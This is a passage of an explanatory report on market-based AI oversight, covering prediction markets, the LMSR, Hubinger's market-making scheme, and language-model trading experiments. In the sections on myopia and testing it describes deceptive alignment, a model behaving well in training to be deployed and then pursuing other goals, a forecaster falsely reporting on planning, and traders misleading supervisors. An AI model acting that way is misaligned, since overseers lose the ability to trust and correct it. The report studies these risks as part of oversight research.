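# Why market-based AI oversight schemes may fail to converge on truth

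## Why trading is expected to correct errors

Scalable oversight methods supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check directly. For example, the supervisor may have no practical way to tell whether a very long program or a verdict on a difficult scientific argument is sound or only plausible. One family of proposals has other AI systems check the work and gives them a stake in the result. These systems compete by trading, betting or selling arguments, and the supervisor treats the resulting price as the best available estimate of whether the answer is right.

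The idea comes from prediction markets, in which people trade claims on future events so that others can use the price as a forecast. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites the Iowa Electronic Markets, which forecast US presidential elections more accurately than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons, and markets inside Hewlett-Packard, which beat the official sales forecasts six times out of eight. Economists usually explain this accuracy by self-interest. If a price is wrong, an informed trader has a reason to buy or sell, and the trade moves the price closer to the correct value. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) calls this intuition arbitrage. An explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that, over the long run, either a prediction market is at least as good as the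 best expert or "you can get rich quick" by betting on the expert's opinion.

### Event contracts and their prices

The basic instrument is the event contract, which pays 1 if a stated proposition settles as true and 0 otherwise. Settlement, such as an official vote count, determines the payment. Suppose the proposition is that a program contains no security flaw, an audit next month will settle it, and the contract trades at 0.60. A trader who puts the probability at 0.8 expects each contract to pay 0.80 on average, so buying one at 0.60 brings an expected profit of 0.20. By the trader's estimate, the purchase has an 80% chance of gaining 0.40 and a 20% chance of losing 0.60.

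Buying pushes the price up and reduces the expected profit on each further contract, until the price reaches 0.80, the trader's own probability, and the trader has no reason to buy more. If the price had been 0.90, the same trader would have sold, receiving 0.90 now and owing 1 if the program proved sound, and selling would have pushed the price down towards 0.80. This is why people read the price as a probability. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) explains that a trader who cares only about average winnings buys at any price below their own probability and sells at any price above it.

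When many traders disagree, it is less clear whose probability the price represents. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) objects that it may not be any particular trader's. Suppose traders of equal wealth each stake everything they have, and the price is one third. A buyer with one dollar gets three contracts, while a seller with one dollar risks two thirds of a dollar on each contract and can supply only one and a half. Supply meets demand only if there are two sellers for every buyer, so the price shows little more than that a third of the traders think the probability is above one third. The average belief across all traders could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.56.

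Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that prices reflect traders' beliefs better when traders dislike risk. Suppose each trader has logarithmic utility, meaning that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the wealth they already have. A trader with wealth y and belief q will then buy y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts at price π, and sell when that number is negative. Because purchases and sales must balance, π equals the average belief weighted by wealth. For other common attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price usually stayed within about a percentage point of the average belief when disagreement was moderate. The gap widened as beliefs spread out and as prices neared 0 or 1.

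### Arbitrage, value and noise traders

In the textbook case, arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling it for more in another. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a Republican-run market that prices a Democratic victory at 0.10 and a Democrat-run market that prices it at 0.90. A trader who buys in the first and sells in the second immediately gains 0.80 and owes nothing later, because the two contracts cancel out at settlement. Such a trade needs no capital and carries no risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) write in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that it brings prices to fundamental value.

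Fundamental value is what an asset is worth given the payments it will make. For an event contract, it is the probability of the proposition given the traders' information. A mispricing is a gap between the price and that value. In a looser sense, arbitrage also means any trade against a mispricing. The purchase at 0.60 is arbitrage in this sense, although it requires capital and can lose money. The classic account of efficient markets avoids these limits by assuming a very large number of tiny arbitrageurs, each risking so little that neither capital nor risk matters to them, whose trades together move the price to fundamental value. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that real arbitrage works like this.

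Black (1986), in *Noise*, thought that nobody could observe the value of a company's stock, and proposed calling a market efficient if the price stayed between half and twice that value. The value of an event contract can eventually be observed, because the contract pays exactly 0 or exactly 1.

Every trade also needs someone on the other side, who is hard to find among well-informed people. Dow and Gorton (2006) explain why in *Noise Traders*. A buyer has to consider what the seller's willingness to sell implies about the asset. After allowing for that, the buyer will pay only prices at which the seller does as well by keeping the asset, so nobody trades. Economists explain actual trading by the presence of noise traders, whose demand does not reflect information about the value of what they trade. In Black's account, some of them mistake noise for information and others simply enjoy trading.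 Their losses pay informed traders for doing research. Their orders also move the price away from value, but Black expected informed traders to trade more aggressively against the error as it grew, so that the price would return towards value, often too gradually for anyone to notice.

### A market maker that always quotes a price

A market in which a few AI systems trade on whether a program has a flaw cannot count on having noise traders. Hanson's solution was to have the operator pay instead. In his market scoring rule, anyone may replace the current probability estimate. Whoever does so is paid according to how accurate the new estimate turns out to be, and pays the previous trader according to how accurate the old one was. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, point out that the operator's expected loss makes trading worthwhile for the traders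 as a group, and that the market can then incorporate even a single trader's information.

The most common version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. It works as an automated market maker that sells contracts on every possible outcome. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold, and let b be a positive number that the operator chooses. The total that traders have paid in is tracked by a cost function:

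C(q) = b ln( Σ exp(qᵢ/b) )

A trade that changes the holdings from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome i is the slope of C with respect to qᵢ, which is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of exp(qⱼ/b) over all outcomes j. The prices therefore always add up to 1.

The cost of moving a price follows in a few lines. Suppose a trader buys contracts on one outcome and raises its price from p to p′. Write S for the sum of the exponential terms of all the other outcomes, which the purchase leaves alone, and T for the sum over every outcome. Since the prices of the other outcomes add up to 1 − p, we have S/T = 1 − p, so T = S/(1 − p) and C = b ln S − b ln(1 − p). Subtracting the value before the trade from the value after it removes S:

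cost of moving the price from p to p′ = b ln( (1 − p)/(1 − p′) )

With b = 100, the trader who wants to move the price from 0.60 to 0.80 pays 100 ln 2, about 69.3, and receives about 98.1 contracts. The trader gains 28.8 if the program is sound and loses the 69.3 if it has a flaw. Since the trader puts the probability that it is sound at 0.8, the expected profit is about 9.2. Moving the price from 0.80 to 0.90 costs another 69.3, and so does moving it from 0.90 to 0.95, because each halving of the remaining distance to 1 costs the same. Moving the price from 0.60 to 0.99 would cost 369 for a possible gain of 50.

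A larger b makes the price harder to move and raises the trader's costs and rewards in the same proportion. It also raises the most the operator can lose. If the market opens with N outcomes at equal prices, that maximum is b ln N, which is 69.3 for two outcomes at b = 100.

A trader who changes the prices from p to p′ makes a profit of b ln p′ᵢ − b ln pᵢ if outcome i occurs, and only the first term depends on what the trader does. That term is a proper scoring rule, meaning a payment rule under which a forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting the probabilities it believes. The trader therefore maximizes its expected profit by moving the prices to match its own probabilities. This guarantee applies to a single trade in isolation, by a trader who cares only about expected profit.

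Researchers already run language models in markets of this kind. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) used the LMSR with b = 100 and two possible answers per question. Each model started with a bankroll (money to stake) of $100, which carried over through 50 questions so that accurate models would gain more to bet with. By the cost formula, a model that staked its entire starting bankroll could move a price from 0.50 to about 0.82.

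### Three meanings of "converge"

A market can converge in three senses. The first is that the price stops moving, which Hanson calls "equilibrium", because nobody wants to change the estimate further until new information arrives. The second is that the price reflects everything the traders know, so that it equals the probability someone would reach after seeing all their private information. The third, which a supervisor wants, is that the price matches the fact, ending up near 1 for true propositions and near 0 for false ones.

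A price can settle without reflecting what the traders collectively know or matching the correct answer. Chen and colleagues give an example with two traders and a contract on whether a candidate will win a presidential election. One trader lives in Iowa and knows whether the candidate will win the caucus there, but not what that implies for the election. The other, an analyst in Washington, knows whether the election result will match the Iowa result or be the opposite, but doesn't know the Iowa result. All four combinations are equally likely, so each trader still sees an even chance of victory and values the contract at 0.50. Neither wants to trade, so neither learns from the other. The price stays at 0.50, even though the two traders' combined information would tell them for certain whether the candidate will win.

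A second contract, on the Iowa caucus, would solve the problem because the local trader would move its price, and the analyst would infer the result from that price and then trade on the election. The deadlock also depends on the Iowa and national results agreeing with probability exactly 0.5. If the probability were 0.6, the local trader would value the election contract at 0.60 after an Iowa win and 0.40 after a loss. The first trade would then reveal the Iowa result, and the analyst could move the price to 1 or 0. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that such deadlocks are rare among all possible cases.

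Ostrovsky identified when the deadlock can occur. He calls a contract non-separable if, for some set of starting probabilities, every trader would value it at the same figure regardless of their private information, even though that figure is wrong in at least one possible state of the world. For every other contract, he proved that the price converges in any equilibrium to the value given the traders' pooled information, even when the traders are few and act strategically. His proof for the scoring-rule market formalises the arbitrage intuition. An outside observer who watches the trading must eventually settle on some belief. If that belief still left the contract's value in doubt, at least one trader could expect to profit by changing the price, and that expected profit would not shrink towards zero. Repeatedly passing it up would contradict the equilibrium assumption that traders maximise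 profit.

The result is strong, but it depends on strong assumptions. Ostrovsky's traders share the same starting beliefs, can move the forecast to any value on their turn, and are paid according to the true value after trading ends. He also assumes that their pooled information is enough to identify the answer, so in his model a price that reflects everything the traders know is also correct. Outside the model, a price can reflect everything the traders know and still be wrong. For example, if every trader has run the same tests on a program and the tests miss a flaw, the price of "no flaw" may stand at 0.95 even though the program has one.

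### The argument in six premises

For trading to correct an error, and for the supervisor to be able to rely on the result, six things have to hold.

- Discovery: some trader can find the error.
- Capital: that trader can stake enough to move the price to where it belongs.
- Patience: the trader can wait for settlement, with the stake tied up in the meantime.
- Motive: correcting the error pays better than leaving it in place.
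- Selection: money passes to accurate traders over time.
- Settlement: the bet pays on the truth.

Correcting any one error depends on a trader discovering it and having the capital, patience and motive to trade on it. If any of these is missing, the price will not reflect the program's flaw, even though someone may know about it or could have found it.

Selection is expected to correct errors over many questions, as traders with mistaken beliefs buy high and sell low, lose money to rational traders, and eventually drop out. Dow and Gorton trace this idea to Milton Friedman in 1953, and *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders*, by De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, describes it as an implicit argument behind the claim that financial markets are efficient. If the price in an oversight market is an average of traders' beliefs weighted by wealth, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz derived, it should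 become more accurate as wealth moves to traders who have been right before.

Traders forecast what a contract will pay at settlement, so the price is a forecast of the truth only to the extent that the payment matches the truth. If a contract pays according to a judge's opinion, the price would be a forecast of that opinion even if the other five premises all held.

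## Oversight schemes in which AI systems trade or bet

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, note that RLHF trains a model on the rater's immediate impression, which may differ from what the rater would think after learning more. RLHF can therefore reward, for example, a program that looks secure but isn't.

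In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) compare the rater of an AI system's output to a buyer who knows less than the seller. The buyer lowers the offer only for visible defects, so the seller gains nothing by fixing hidden ones. Market-based oversight pays other AI systems to reveal what the rater has missed.

A developer can use an oversight scheme during training, to make honesty the most rewarding policy for a model, or afterwards, to catch false answers. The best-known scheme is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. A debater has a reason to tell the truth if it expects its opponent to expose a lie. The first market-based proposal grew out of debate.

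### How market making works

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, replaces the two debaters with a forecaster, M, and a trader, Adv (short for adversary). In the simplest version the question has a yes-or-no answer, and a human judge gives an opinion at the end. One training run goes as follows:

1. M reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes".
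2. Adv reads the same material, may put questions to M, and writes the argument that it expects to change M's prediction most.
3. M reads the new argument and predicts again.
4. The loop repeats until M's predictions stop changing, or until it reaches a set number of rounds.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability.

The developer then adjusts both models to reduce their losses, which are numbers that measure how badly each model did. Let pₜ be M's prediction in round t and h be the judge's final probability.

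M's loss in round t = −h ln pₜ − (1 − h) ln(1 − pₜ)

Adv's loss in round t = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

M's loss is the logarithmic scoring rule from Hanson's market, with the judge's opinion in place of the outcome, and it is smallest when pₜ equals h. If M assigns probabilities to several possible final opinions of the judge, its best prediction is the average of those opinions, weighted by their probabilities.

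Adv's loss falls as M's next prediction moves further from the current one, in either direction. The last round has no next prediction, so the judge's final probability can be used instead. The loss measures changes in M's prediction, although Hubinger informally describes Adv as trying to change what the judge thinks. Using M's predictions means the judge has to give only one opinion per run, however many arguments Adv makes.

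Suppose the question is whether a program is free of security flaws, and the run lasts three rounds. The judge ends at h = 0.10.

| Round | M's prediction | Adv's argument | Adv's loss | M's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | One function copies user input without checking its length | −0.40 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.30 | Every other function cuts the input to 64 characters before passing it on | −0.45 | 0.44 |
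| 3 | 0.75 | Some characters take up four bytes, and the function has room for only 64 bytes | −0.65 | 1.28 |

M's lowest possible loss here is 0.33, which it would get by predicting 0.10. It did worst in round 3, after reading two accurate arguments. Training pushes all three predictions towards 0.10, including the first, which M made before reading any argument. A fully trained M would start at 0.10 and stay there, because it would already have allowed for everything Adv could raise.

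The developer then keeps M and discards Adv. M answers new questions on its own by forecasting what the judge would think after seeing all the relevant information.

For questions with more than two possible answers, M assigns a probability to each text the judge might write, which a language model can do directly. Hubinger expects this version to cover every argument that could convince the judge, whereas a debate shows the judge only the two most convincing positions.

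### The analogy with a market

Hubinger arrived at the proposal by imagining a trader who can take an action that changes the true probability of the event being traded to p′. The market price is p, and the trader's stake, k, is too small to move it. If p′ is higher than p, the trader first buys k/p contracts and expects a profit of k(p′ − p)/p. If p′ is lower, the trader bets against the event and expects a profit of k(p − p′)/(1 − p). At a price of 0.70, a trader with $10 would expect to earn $13.33 from an action that lowers the probability to 0.30, and $2.86 from one that raises it to 0.90.

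When traders can influence the event they bet on, the most profitable action in either direction is the one that moves the event's probability furthest from the price. If the price is stable, no available action would move the probability much, because a trader would already have taken any action that did. The price should therefore equal the probability after all possible manipulation, even if none of it has happened yet. In market making, the event is the judge's final "yes" and the manipulations are arguments. A stable prediction from M would then be the opinion that no further argument could shift.

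The analogy between Adv and a real trader is inexact. At a price of 0.90, a real trader would earn seven times as much from a fall to 0.82 as from a rise to 1 with the same stake, because bets against a near-certain event pay so well. Adv's loss gives slightly more credit for the rise, so Adv has less reason than a real trader to attack a confident prediction.

The other difference is that Adv stakes nothing. In Hanson's market, a trader has to pay for contracts to move the price from 0.70 to 0.10, while Adv only has to write a sentence that changes M's forecast of the judge. A lack of capital therefore cannot keep M's prediction wrong, but there is also no trading cost to deter bad arguments.

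Hubinger expects Adv itself to expose bad arguments. Each argument comes with a stored copy of the Adv that wrote it, and Adv can question that copy or inspect its internal workings in later rounds. Early in training, Adv can therefore earn one reward for misleading M in round 2 and another in round 3 for exposing the lie and moving M's prediction back. The incentive to lie disappears only once M has learned that lies are always exposed and so stops reacting to them. This requires every lie to be detectable and the judge to accept the correction. Hubinger acknowledges that the scheme could instead settle into a state where false arguments persuade the judge better than true ones.

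### Why both models must be myopic

Both models have to be myopic, meaning each reduces its loss in the current round and ignores its effect on later rounds. An Adv that planned ahead could release what it knows in small pieces and collect a reward for each. A myopic Adv does best by putting everything that supports its chosen direction into one argument.

M's predictions can affect the opinion it is predicting, because Adv responds to M's prediction and the judge reads Adv's response. If M planned ahead, it could make predictions that draw out arguments leading to an easily predictable verdict. A perfect prediction has a loss of 0.67 when the judge ends at 0.60 but 0.06 when the judge ends at 0.99, so M would gain from steering the judge towards certainty, whether or not the evidence justified it. Hubinger therefore wants M to predict as if its own output had no influence on the result.

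Myopia also has to make Adv take M's current expectations as given and ignore how its own habits shape them. Once M predicts the judge's settled opinion from the start, Adv earns nothing in any round. Adv would earn more if M had learned to expect erratic arguments, because M could then no longer predict the judge's final opinion.

Planning across training runs is a danger in debate as well. A model that cares about later runs might behave well during training so that developers deploy it, and then pursue other goals. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. A debater has to plan within a debate to argue well, so an inspector would have to check whether its planning extends beyond the current debate. In market making, neither model should plan beyond a single round, so an inspector only has to check whether a model plans ahead at all. Hubinger thinks this check should be considerably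 easier, and regards that as market making's main advantage over debate in preventing deceptive alignment.

During training, M, the proposed inspector, would also answer questions about whether either model had started to plan ahead, and its answers would add a penalty to that model's loss. M would have to become good at answering these questions before either model became deceptive, because a deceptive M could falsely report that neither was planning ahead.

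### The test by Gho and colleagues

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a project for a 2024 course, Holmes showed that openly available language models could play both roles, but did not implement the training steps. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a much larger test of 16 models from three families, also without training. In each trial, the same model played both the forecaster and the trader.

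The forecaster began with a claim, its reasoning and a prediction between 0 and 1. The trader then wrote a one-sentence argument to raise or lower that prediction as much as possible, and was told not to make up information. The forecaster made a new prediction after each argument, up to ten arguments. The trial ended earlier if the last three predictions were within 0.2 of one another.

Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the forecaster's first and last judgements. The table gives the average change for each family, in percentage points.

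| Benchmark | Subject | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples Dilemmas | Everyday ethical dilemmas from online forums | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | General knowledge and everyday reasoning | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS Commonsense | Basic moral intuitions | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS Justice | Fairness and impartiality | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

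Results varied widely around these averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 model-benchmark combinations, and OpenAI's two open-weight models each lost accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA comes mostly from its 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three Llama models gained an average of 1 point. The GPT figure for ETHICS Justice seems to leave out GPT-4.1 nano, which gained 2.5 points, because the average for all five GPT models is −0.3.

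Among Qwen models, those with 4 to 14 billion parameters gained the most on ETHICS Justice, improving by 18 to 20 points. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models reason well enough to use the arguments but are still uncertain enough to change their answers. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than under debate, although debate improved more from its own starting point in some configurations.

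The trial had no judge, so the forecaster estimated the answer directly, and the researchers checked its estimate against the benchmark. The experiment shows that reading arguments from a copy of itself often improves a model's answer. Some of the gain could come from having more attempts, since the baseline was a single first answer. Begin and colleagues found that three rounds of self-revision lowered a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 9.2 points, which counts against that explanation. But that result comes from one 8B Llama model, and the Llama 8B model in the market-making test also became slightly less accurate on that benchmark.

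Neither player had a reason to deceive the other. The trader was told not to invent facts, and it knew nothing the forecaster did not. But scalable oversight is needed when a more capable system may gain from misleading its supervisor. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test deceptive players.

Accuracy is also a weak measure of incentives. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a scheme in which the judge believes whatever the AI claims. It would be very accurate with current models, which usually choose the right answer, but it would provide no oversight. They propose measuring how much higher an AI scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and 0.6 to the false answer when the AI argues for that instead, the difference in logarithms is about 0.29. They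 applied this measure to debate but not to market making, and Gho and colleagues did not measure what a lying trader would have gained.

The stopping rule checks only whether the predictions are stable. Predictions of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.94 end the trial even if the claim is false. The trial can also end while the predictions are moving steadily toward the opposite answer. For example, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55 lie within 0.2 of one another, so the trial stops with the answer still "yes", although one more step of the same size would change it to "no".

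### Markets and wagers with several models

Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) lets any number of models trade on the same question. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), each trader receives £1000, and the traders take turns to buy, sell or hold. Begin and colleagues run a market with ten agents and three rounds of trading per question, and they settle each contract using the answer in a dataset. In these markets, a model changes the price by staking money and does not have to explain why.

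*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes a pilot that is closer to oversight because its bets are about other models' work. Six models answered 100 items, and three others predicted which answers would be right. In one version, the predictors also put a stake on each prediction from a bankroll they tracked across rounds. The stake was meant to show the predictor's confidence, which a prediction of "right" or "wrong" alone does not show.

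It is possible to combine forecasts without any trading. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, have each model submit one prediction and one wager, and average the predictions using the wagers as weights. Once the outcome is known, a model that wagered w receives

w(s − b − cw)

where s is the score of its prediction under a proper scoring rule, b is a benchmark computed only from the other models' reports, and c is a positive constant. Suppose the model expects to beat the benchmark by A. Its expected payment is wA − cw², which is largest at w = A/(2c). A model that expects twice the advantage therefore wagers twice as much, and one that expects to do worse than the benchmark wagers nothing. Under an older mechanism with no cw term, a rational model would wager either nothing or the maximum, which says little about how much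 weight it deserves.

Since b does not depend on the model's own report, each model does best by predicting honestly, whatever the others do. The models learned how much to wager from past payments. On four question-answering benchmarks and one forecasting benchmark, the combined predictions were about as accurate as those of methods that learn the weights centrally. The models could have influence without accumulated wealth, but every question needed a revealed outcome, both for the models to learn from and to settle the wagers.

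### Bets without an observable outcome

For most tasks in scalable oversight, nobody can look up the right answer. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market where traders submit evidence as well as bets, and which can be settled on that evidence. Its main example is a contract on which of two language models is better at some task, with test questions as the evidence. The LMSR liquidity parameter b falls as good evidence accumulates, so a given sum moves the price further later in the market. Another language model checks the submissions, and traders who disagree with it can stake money on a dispute.

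After K pieces of evidence, the market closes and a weighted lottery picks the winner, with the odds depending on the share of the evidence that supports each side. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the other answers 60. If a setting called the temperature is 0.1, the first model wins the lottery with probability 0.73. The lottery prevents any single piece of evidence from deciding the result, but a well-informed price would stop at 0.73 even if every trader were certain that the first model was better. Lowering the temperature to 0.02 would raise that probability to 0.99.

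Another option is to settle the bet on the last trader's forecast. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2023), the market has a fixed chance of ending after each forecast. It then pays all but a few traders according to how close their forecasts were to the final one. The argument for using the final forecast as a stand-in for the truth is that the last trader has seen every earlier forecast and so has the most information.

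Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose rewarding information that improves a decision, which extends market making beyond yes-or-no questions. Copies of one AI system take turns adding information until the next copy predicts that adding more would earn no reward. The human evaluator then uses all the information to judge how much each copy's contribution improved the decision, and rewards the copy accordingly.

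Peer prediction rewards a model when its answer helps predict other models' answers, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The reward for the participant whose answer the expert read is the increase in the logarithm of that probability.

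### The designs compared

The number of traders affects the chance that one of them will find an error. The premises about capital and selection become relevant when traders' bankrolls persist, and a distant settlement date requires traders to be patient. The last column shows what the price or score forecasts.

| Design | Traders | Persistent bankroll | Settlement date | What settles the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
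| Market making, Hubinger | One, facing one forecaster | No | None fixed; the run ends when predictions stop moving or after a set number of rounds | The judge's final opinion |
| Market-making test, Gho and colleagues | One, a copy of the forecaster | No | None fixed; at most ten judgements | Nothing; the players receive no payment |
| LMSR market, Begin and colleagues | Ten | Yes, over 50 questions | Yes, after three rounds of trading | The dataset's answer |
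| Bets on other models' answers, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* | Three | Yes, across rounds | Yes, when the answers are marked | Whether the answer was correct |
| One-time wagers, Luo and colleagues | Any number | No | Yes, when the outcome is known | The observed outcome |
| Evidence market, Hossain and colleagues | Any number | Not required | Either a fixed date or the arrival of K pieces of evidence | An outside fact, or a lottery weighted by the evidence |
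| Self-resolving market, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* | Any number, in sequence | Not required | None fixed; the market ends at random | The final trader's forecast |
| Payment for useful information, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh | As many copies of one system as needed | No | None fixed; ends when no copy expects to gain | The evaluator's final estimate |
| Peer prediction, Qiu and colleagues | Any number above one | No | None needed; scoring can follow at once | Other participants' answers, as predicted by an expert model |

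## Limited capital and losses before settlement

A trader who finds an error in a price needs money to correct it, and may need more before the trade pays off. Shleifer and Vishny illustrate this with two futures contracts on the same German government bond, one costing DM240,000 in London and the other DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt gains DM5,000 once the two prices meet. But the exchanges require an initial deposit of DM6,500, and if the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 first, the exchange there demands another DM5,000. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though the trade would have made money.

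Shleifer and Vishny's 1997 model adds a second difficulty. The people who understand a mispricing usually invest other people's money, and their clients may withdraw it after a loss.

### The Shleifer–Vishny model

The model follows one asset over three periods. Arbitrageurs know its fundamental value, V. Outside investors supply the arbitrageurs' money but don't know V or understand the trade. Noise traders may undervalue the asset in periods 1 and 2, and everyone learns V in period 3. An arbitrageur who can hold the asset until then therefore faces no risk.

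Let Sₜ measure the noise traders' pessimism in period t, so that they spend V − Sₜ on the asset in total. Arbitrageurs start with funds F₁ and invest D₁ of them in period 1. If the asset is still too cheap in period 2, they invest everything they have left, F₂. Since there is one unit of the asset, its price equals the total that the two groups spend on it:

p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

The arbitrageurs' funds are smaller than the noise traders' pessimism, so they can reduce the mispricing but not remove it. What they have in period 2 depends on how their first investment has done:

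F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁)

The expression D₁(1 − p₂/p₁) is the loss on that investment, and a describes how investors respond to it. If a is 0, they replace the lost money. If a is 1, they neither add nor withdraw money. If a is above 1, they withdraw some of what remains. Shleifer and Vishny call this performance-based arbitrage, because investors allocate money based on past returns rather than the return the trade now offers.

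Investors have good reason to behave this way. A loss could come from chance, from noise traders becoming temporarily more pessimistic, or from an arbitrageur's lack of skill, and investors can't tell which. If they knew that all arbitrageurs were equally able, a loss would be a reason to invest more.

### How much each effect adds

In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, V = 1, F₁ = 0.2, S₁ = 0.3, S₂ = 0.4 and a = 1.2. The arbitrageurs invest all 0.2 in period 1, which raises the price from 0.70 to 0.90. In period 2, pessimism deepens. The price and the funds now depend on each other, because a lower price means a larger loss, which leaves less money to support the price. Substituting the equation for funds into the equation for price gives p₂ = 0.56 + 0.2667p₂, so the price falls to 0.7636 and the funds shrink to 0.1636.

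Changing a shows how much of the fall comes from each cause.

| Case | Arbitrageurs' funds in period 2 | Price in period 2 | Share of the asset they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited capital | As much as they need | 1.00 | As much as they need |
| Investors replace losses (a = 0) | 0.200 | 0.800 | 25.0% |
| Losses but no withdrawals (a = 1) | 0.171 | 0.771 | 22.2% |
| Losses and withdrawals (a = 1.2) | 0.164 | 0.764 | 21.4% |
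| No arbitrageurs | 0 | 0.600 | 0% |

Most of the mispricing, 0.20 of 0.236, exists because the arbitrageurs never had enough money. The loss itself adds about 0.029 and the withdrawals only 0.008. Withdrawals matter much more if investors react strongly. With the same first investment, the price would fall to 0.72 at a = 2. At a = 3, the arbitrageurs would lose all their funds and the price would fall to 0.60.

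The last column shows what arbitrageurs do with the asset. They held 22.2% of it in period 1. If investors replace the arbitrageurs' losses, the arbitrageurs buy more as the asset gets cheaper, and if a is 1, they keep what they have. If investors withdraw money, the arbitrageurs have to sell, even though money left in the asset would now earn 31% by period 3, compared with 11% at the earlier price. Each additional 0.01 of pessimism lowers the price by about 0.0136 in this example.

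Arbitrageurs may also hold money back in case the mispricing gets worse. In the example, they do so when the probability of deeper pessimism is above about 0.35. At a probability of 0.5, they invest only 0.174 at first. The first price is therefore 0.874 instead of 0.90, but the second price falls less, to 0.777.

Shleifer and Vishny's conclusion is about extreme cases, in which arbitrageurs have already invested everything and the mispricing then grows. They don't conclude that performance-based funding always makes markets less accurate. The arbitrageurs in their model make money on average. If prices recovered in stages, the first gains would attract new funds and could speed up the rest of the recovery.

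*Limits of Arbitrage* (Franzoni, 2026) describes Tiger, a hedge fund that refused to hold technology stocks during the boom of the late 1990s. Its investors withdrew money while those stocks kept rising, and it closed in March 2000, just as prices began to collapse. Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi studied the 2007–2009 financial crisis and found that withdrawals by investors explained 43% of hedge funds' heavy selling of stocks. Withdrawals and the funds' borrowing together explained 78%. Mutual funds, which do not borrow heavily, barely sold.

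### Noise trader risk

Arbitrageurs in the Shleifer–Vishny model are risk-neutral. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) had already shown that risk aversion can keep a price wrong when investors have to sell soon.

Their model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r, in every period. One always costs 1, so the other should cost 1 as well. But the second asset is in limited supply, and a share μ of investors are noise traders who misjudge its next price by an amount ρₜ. This error averages ρ* and has variance σ². Every investor buys when young and must sell when old, so even a rational investor has to worry about what the next generation of noise traders will believe. The resulting price is

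pₜ = 1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

where γ measures how much investors dislike risk. The terms have the following meanings:

- 1 is the fundamental value.
- μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) is the effect of current opinion. It raises the price when noise traders are more optimistic than usual and lowers it when they are less so.
- μρ*/r is the effect of their average optimism or pessimism.
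- 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²) is the discount that investors demand for the risk that noise traders will have changed their minds by the time they sell.

Suppose half the investors are noise traders who are right on average, with r = 0.1, γ = 1 and σ = 0.1. The discount is then 0.041, and the asset costs about 0.96 on average even though its dividend is certain. In a period when noise traders undervalue it by 0.1, the price falls to about 0.91. Rational investors know the asset is too cheap, but buying more would expose them to the risk that its price falls further next period.

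De Long and colleagues point out that this risk deters arbitrage only when the noise traders' mistakes last about as long as the rational investors' horizon, or longer. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, report later work showing that the price would return to 1 if the model limited borrowing or ruled out negative prices, but they still regard the broader point as important. An event contract can't have a negative price and pays a definite amount at settlement, so other traders' changes of mind are a risk only to a trader who has to sell before then.

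### Which costs apply to AI traders

Gromb and Vayanos divide the costs of arbitrage into four groups: risk, short-selling costs, limits on borrowing, and limits on money from investors. Noise trader risk falls under risk, and performance-based arbitrage falls under limits on money from investors. The table applies these groups to agents in a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), and splits risk into its two kinds.

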